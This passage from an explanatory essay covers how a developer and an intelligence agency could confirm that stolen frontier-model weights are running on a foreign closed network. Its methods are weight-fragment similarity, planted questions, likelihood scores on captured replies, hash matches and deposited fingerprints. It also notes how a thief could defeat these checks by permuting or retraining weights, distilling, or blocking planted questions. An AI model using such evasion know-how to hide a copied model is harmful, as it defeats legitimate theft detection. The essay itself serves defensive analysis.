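To check a model on a closed network, a developer would depend on what a spy or hacker could bring out. The table sorts these possibilities by what the developer could do with them.

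| What the agency obtains | What the developer could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole weights file | Compare it with the original, or run it | Several terabytes are hard to move unnoticed |
| A small piece of the file | Compare it with the original | The thief may have rearranged or retrained the weights |
| A person or hidden program that can query the model | Ask planted questions or run an intrinsic test | The operator may log the questions |
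| Captured questions and replies | Calculate how likely its own model was to write those replies | A distilled model may write much the same |
| An intercepted message about a theft | Usually nothing, but it can search its network for a break-in | The writer may be wrong or boasting |
| A defector's account | Search its network for a break-in | The defector may know only rumours |

A small piece of the file would do almost as well as the whole. If two unrelated lists each hold n random weights with an average of zero, their cosine similarity is typically within about

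1 / √n

of zero. With a million weights, that is 0.001. At one byte per weight, a million weights take up one megabyte, about as much as a small photograph, while a model with 5 trillion weights fills 5 terabytes.

The agent doesn't even need to know which part of the file the piece came from, because the developer can slide it along its own file and compute the similarity at every position. With 5 trillion positions, the best score that an unrelated model would reach by luck is about

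0.001 × √(2 ln(5 × 10¹²)) ≈ 0.008

whereas an unchanged copy would score 1 at the right position. Real weights are not perfectly random, so the lucky scores would be somewhat higher, but there is plenty of room between 0.008 and 1. The method fails if the thief has changed the order of the weights, which is possible without affecting how the model behaves. The developer would then need a larger piece and a more elaborate comparison.

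A source like Vetrov who can use the model but can't copy it could type in a planted question. An agency that had broken into the network could do the same with a stolen password. Using the password might be safer for the people involved, but repeated logins at odd hours could attract attention.

Captured questions and replies are a harder case. The agency might intercept a ministry's ordinary conversations with its model without being able to ask anything itself. Nobody at the ministry is likely to type a planted phrase by accident, so the developer would have to work with whatever people had asked. It could give each captured question to its own model and record the probability that its model assigns to each token of the captured reply. It would do the same with the most plausible alternative, such as a leading open model, and add up the differences:

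S = Σ [ln p(own model) − ln p(alternative)]

A positive S favours the developer's model. Suppose the suspect is a copy and the difference averages 0.01 per token. Over a reply of 1,000 tokens, S would be about 10, so the developer's model would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the alternative to write that reply.

The 0.01 is invented, and the result depends on how well the alternative is chosen. A model distilled from the developer's might produce nearly the same replies, but the developer couldn't include it in the comparison without a copy of it. Hidden instructions that the agency failed to capture would also distort the probabilities. Captured replies could give an agency a good reason to seek better access, but they would seldom be enough to determine whether a model was copied or distilled.

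Intercepted messages and defectors usually provide nothing to test. An official who writes "we have their model" could mean stolen weights, a distilled imitation or a paid account. One exception is a message that includes a hash of the weights file. Engineers often send the hash of a large file so the recipient can check that it arrived intact. If an intercepted hash matched one in the developer's private records, the writer would almost certainly have handled that exact file or had access to those records. The match would not show whether anyone was running the model.

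A defector's story can also lead to better evidence. If the defector says that the files left through a certain contractor in March, the developer can search its March logs for the transfer. Finding it would confirm a theft without any fingerprint, but it wouldn't show which of the thief's current models descends from the stolen one.

### Sharing the secrets

The agency has the captured material, and the developer has the original weights and the planted secrets. Each has reasons not to show the other what it holds.

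If a developer gives its secret questions to an agency, more people can leak them. If the questions leaked, every thief could train the answers out of its copy or block the questions. If an agency gives captured material to a developer, a file name or the style of a conversation could reveal which building the material came from and perhaps who took it. The person who stole the weights may still work for the developer, and an urgent request for the model's fingerprints would warn that person that somebody had found the copy.

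American developers and the government already share less sensitive information. The Next Web reported that the White House committed in April to passing intelligence about distillation campaigns to AI companies. OpenAI shared the findings from its July investigation through government channels and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. These exchanges concern suspicious accounts, which a company can block without learning how an agency works. There seems to be no public programme for sharing fingerprints.

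Developers could avoid some of the difficulties by depositing fingerprints in advance. Each developer might give an agency a million weights from each of several parts of every new model. Nobody could run the model with these samples, since a million is 0.00002% of the weights in a 5-trillion-weight model, but the agency could compare them with any file it captured. If the deposits were routine, nobody at the developer would know when the agency used one. The agency would still have to protect the samples, because a thief who obtained them would know which parts of the copy to alter.

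Planted questions could work in a similar way. The developer would deposit each question with a hash of the expected answer, rather than the answer itself. A source would ask the question, and the agency would check whether the hash of the reply matched. The answer would have to be long and unpredictable, because anyone with the hash could find a single common word by hashing the whole dictionary. The model would also have to repeat the answer exactly, since a reply that differed by one comma would not match. A leak of the questions could still help a thief block them.

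### Why a match might stay secret

Even a successful check might never become public. If only 50 people in a foreign ministry can query the model, the ministry would learn from an announced match that one of them was a spy or that somebody had broken into its network. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching how the model is used. The developer might also object to publishing the evidence, since a planted question is much less useful once it is public.

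Diplomacy also affects the timing of public accusations. Kratsios's memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and the September advisory came shortly before further talks between the two. The government accused Chinese companies anyway both times, but only of distillation, which much of the industry already suspected. Accusing the Chinese state of stealing a frontier model would be more serious, and a president might withhold that accusation to protect a negotiation or use it privately as leverage.

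A prosecution would make some evidence public, but a court would want to know how investigators got the copy. If a human source supplied it, prosecutors may decide not to bring charges. They would have an easier case if investigators later found the same model on a server they could seize by warrant. Investigators would then have used the intelligence to find the server, and the public evidence would come from the server itself.

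Official silence is therefore only weak evidence that the government knows of no theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance that American agencies knew of a state theft of frontier weights, and that they would have announced 40% of such cases by now. Given that they have announced none, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80) ≈ 13%

If they would have announced only one case in ten, it falls to about 18%. Neither figure includes thefts that the agencies have missed.
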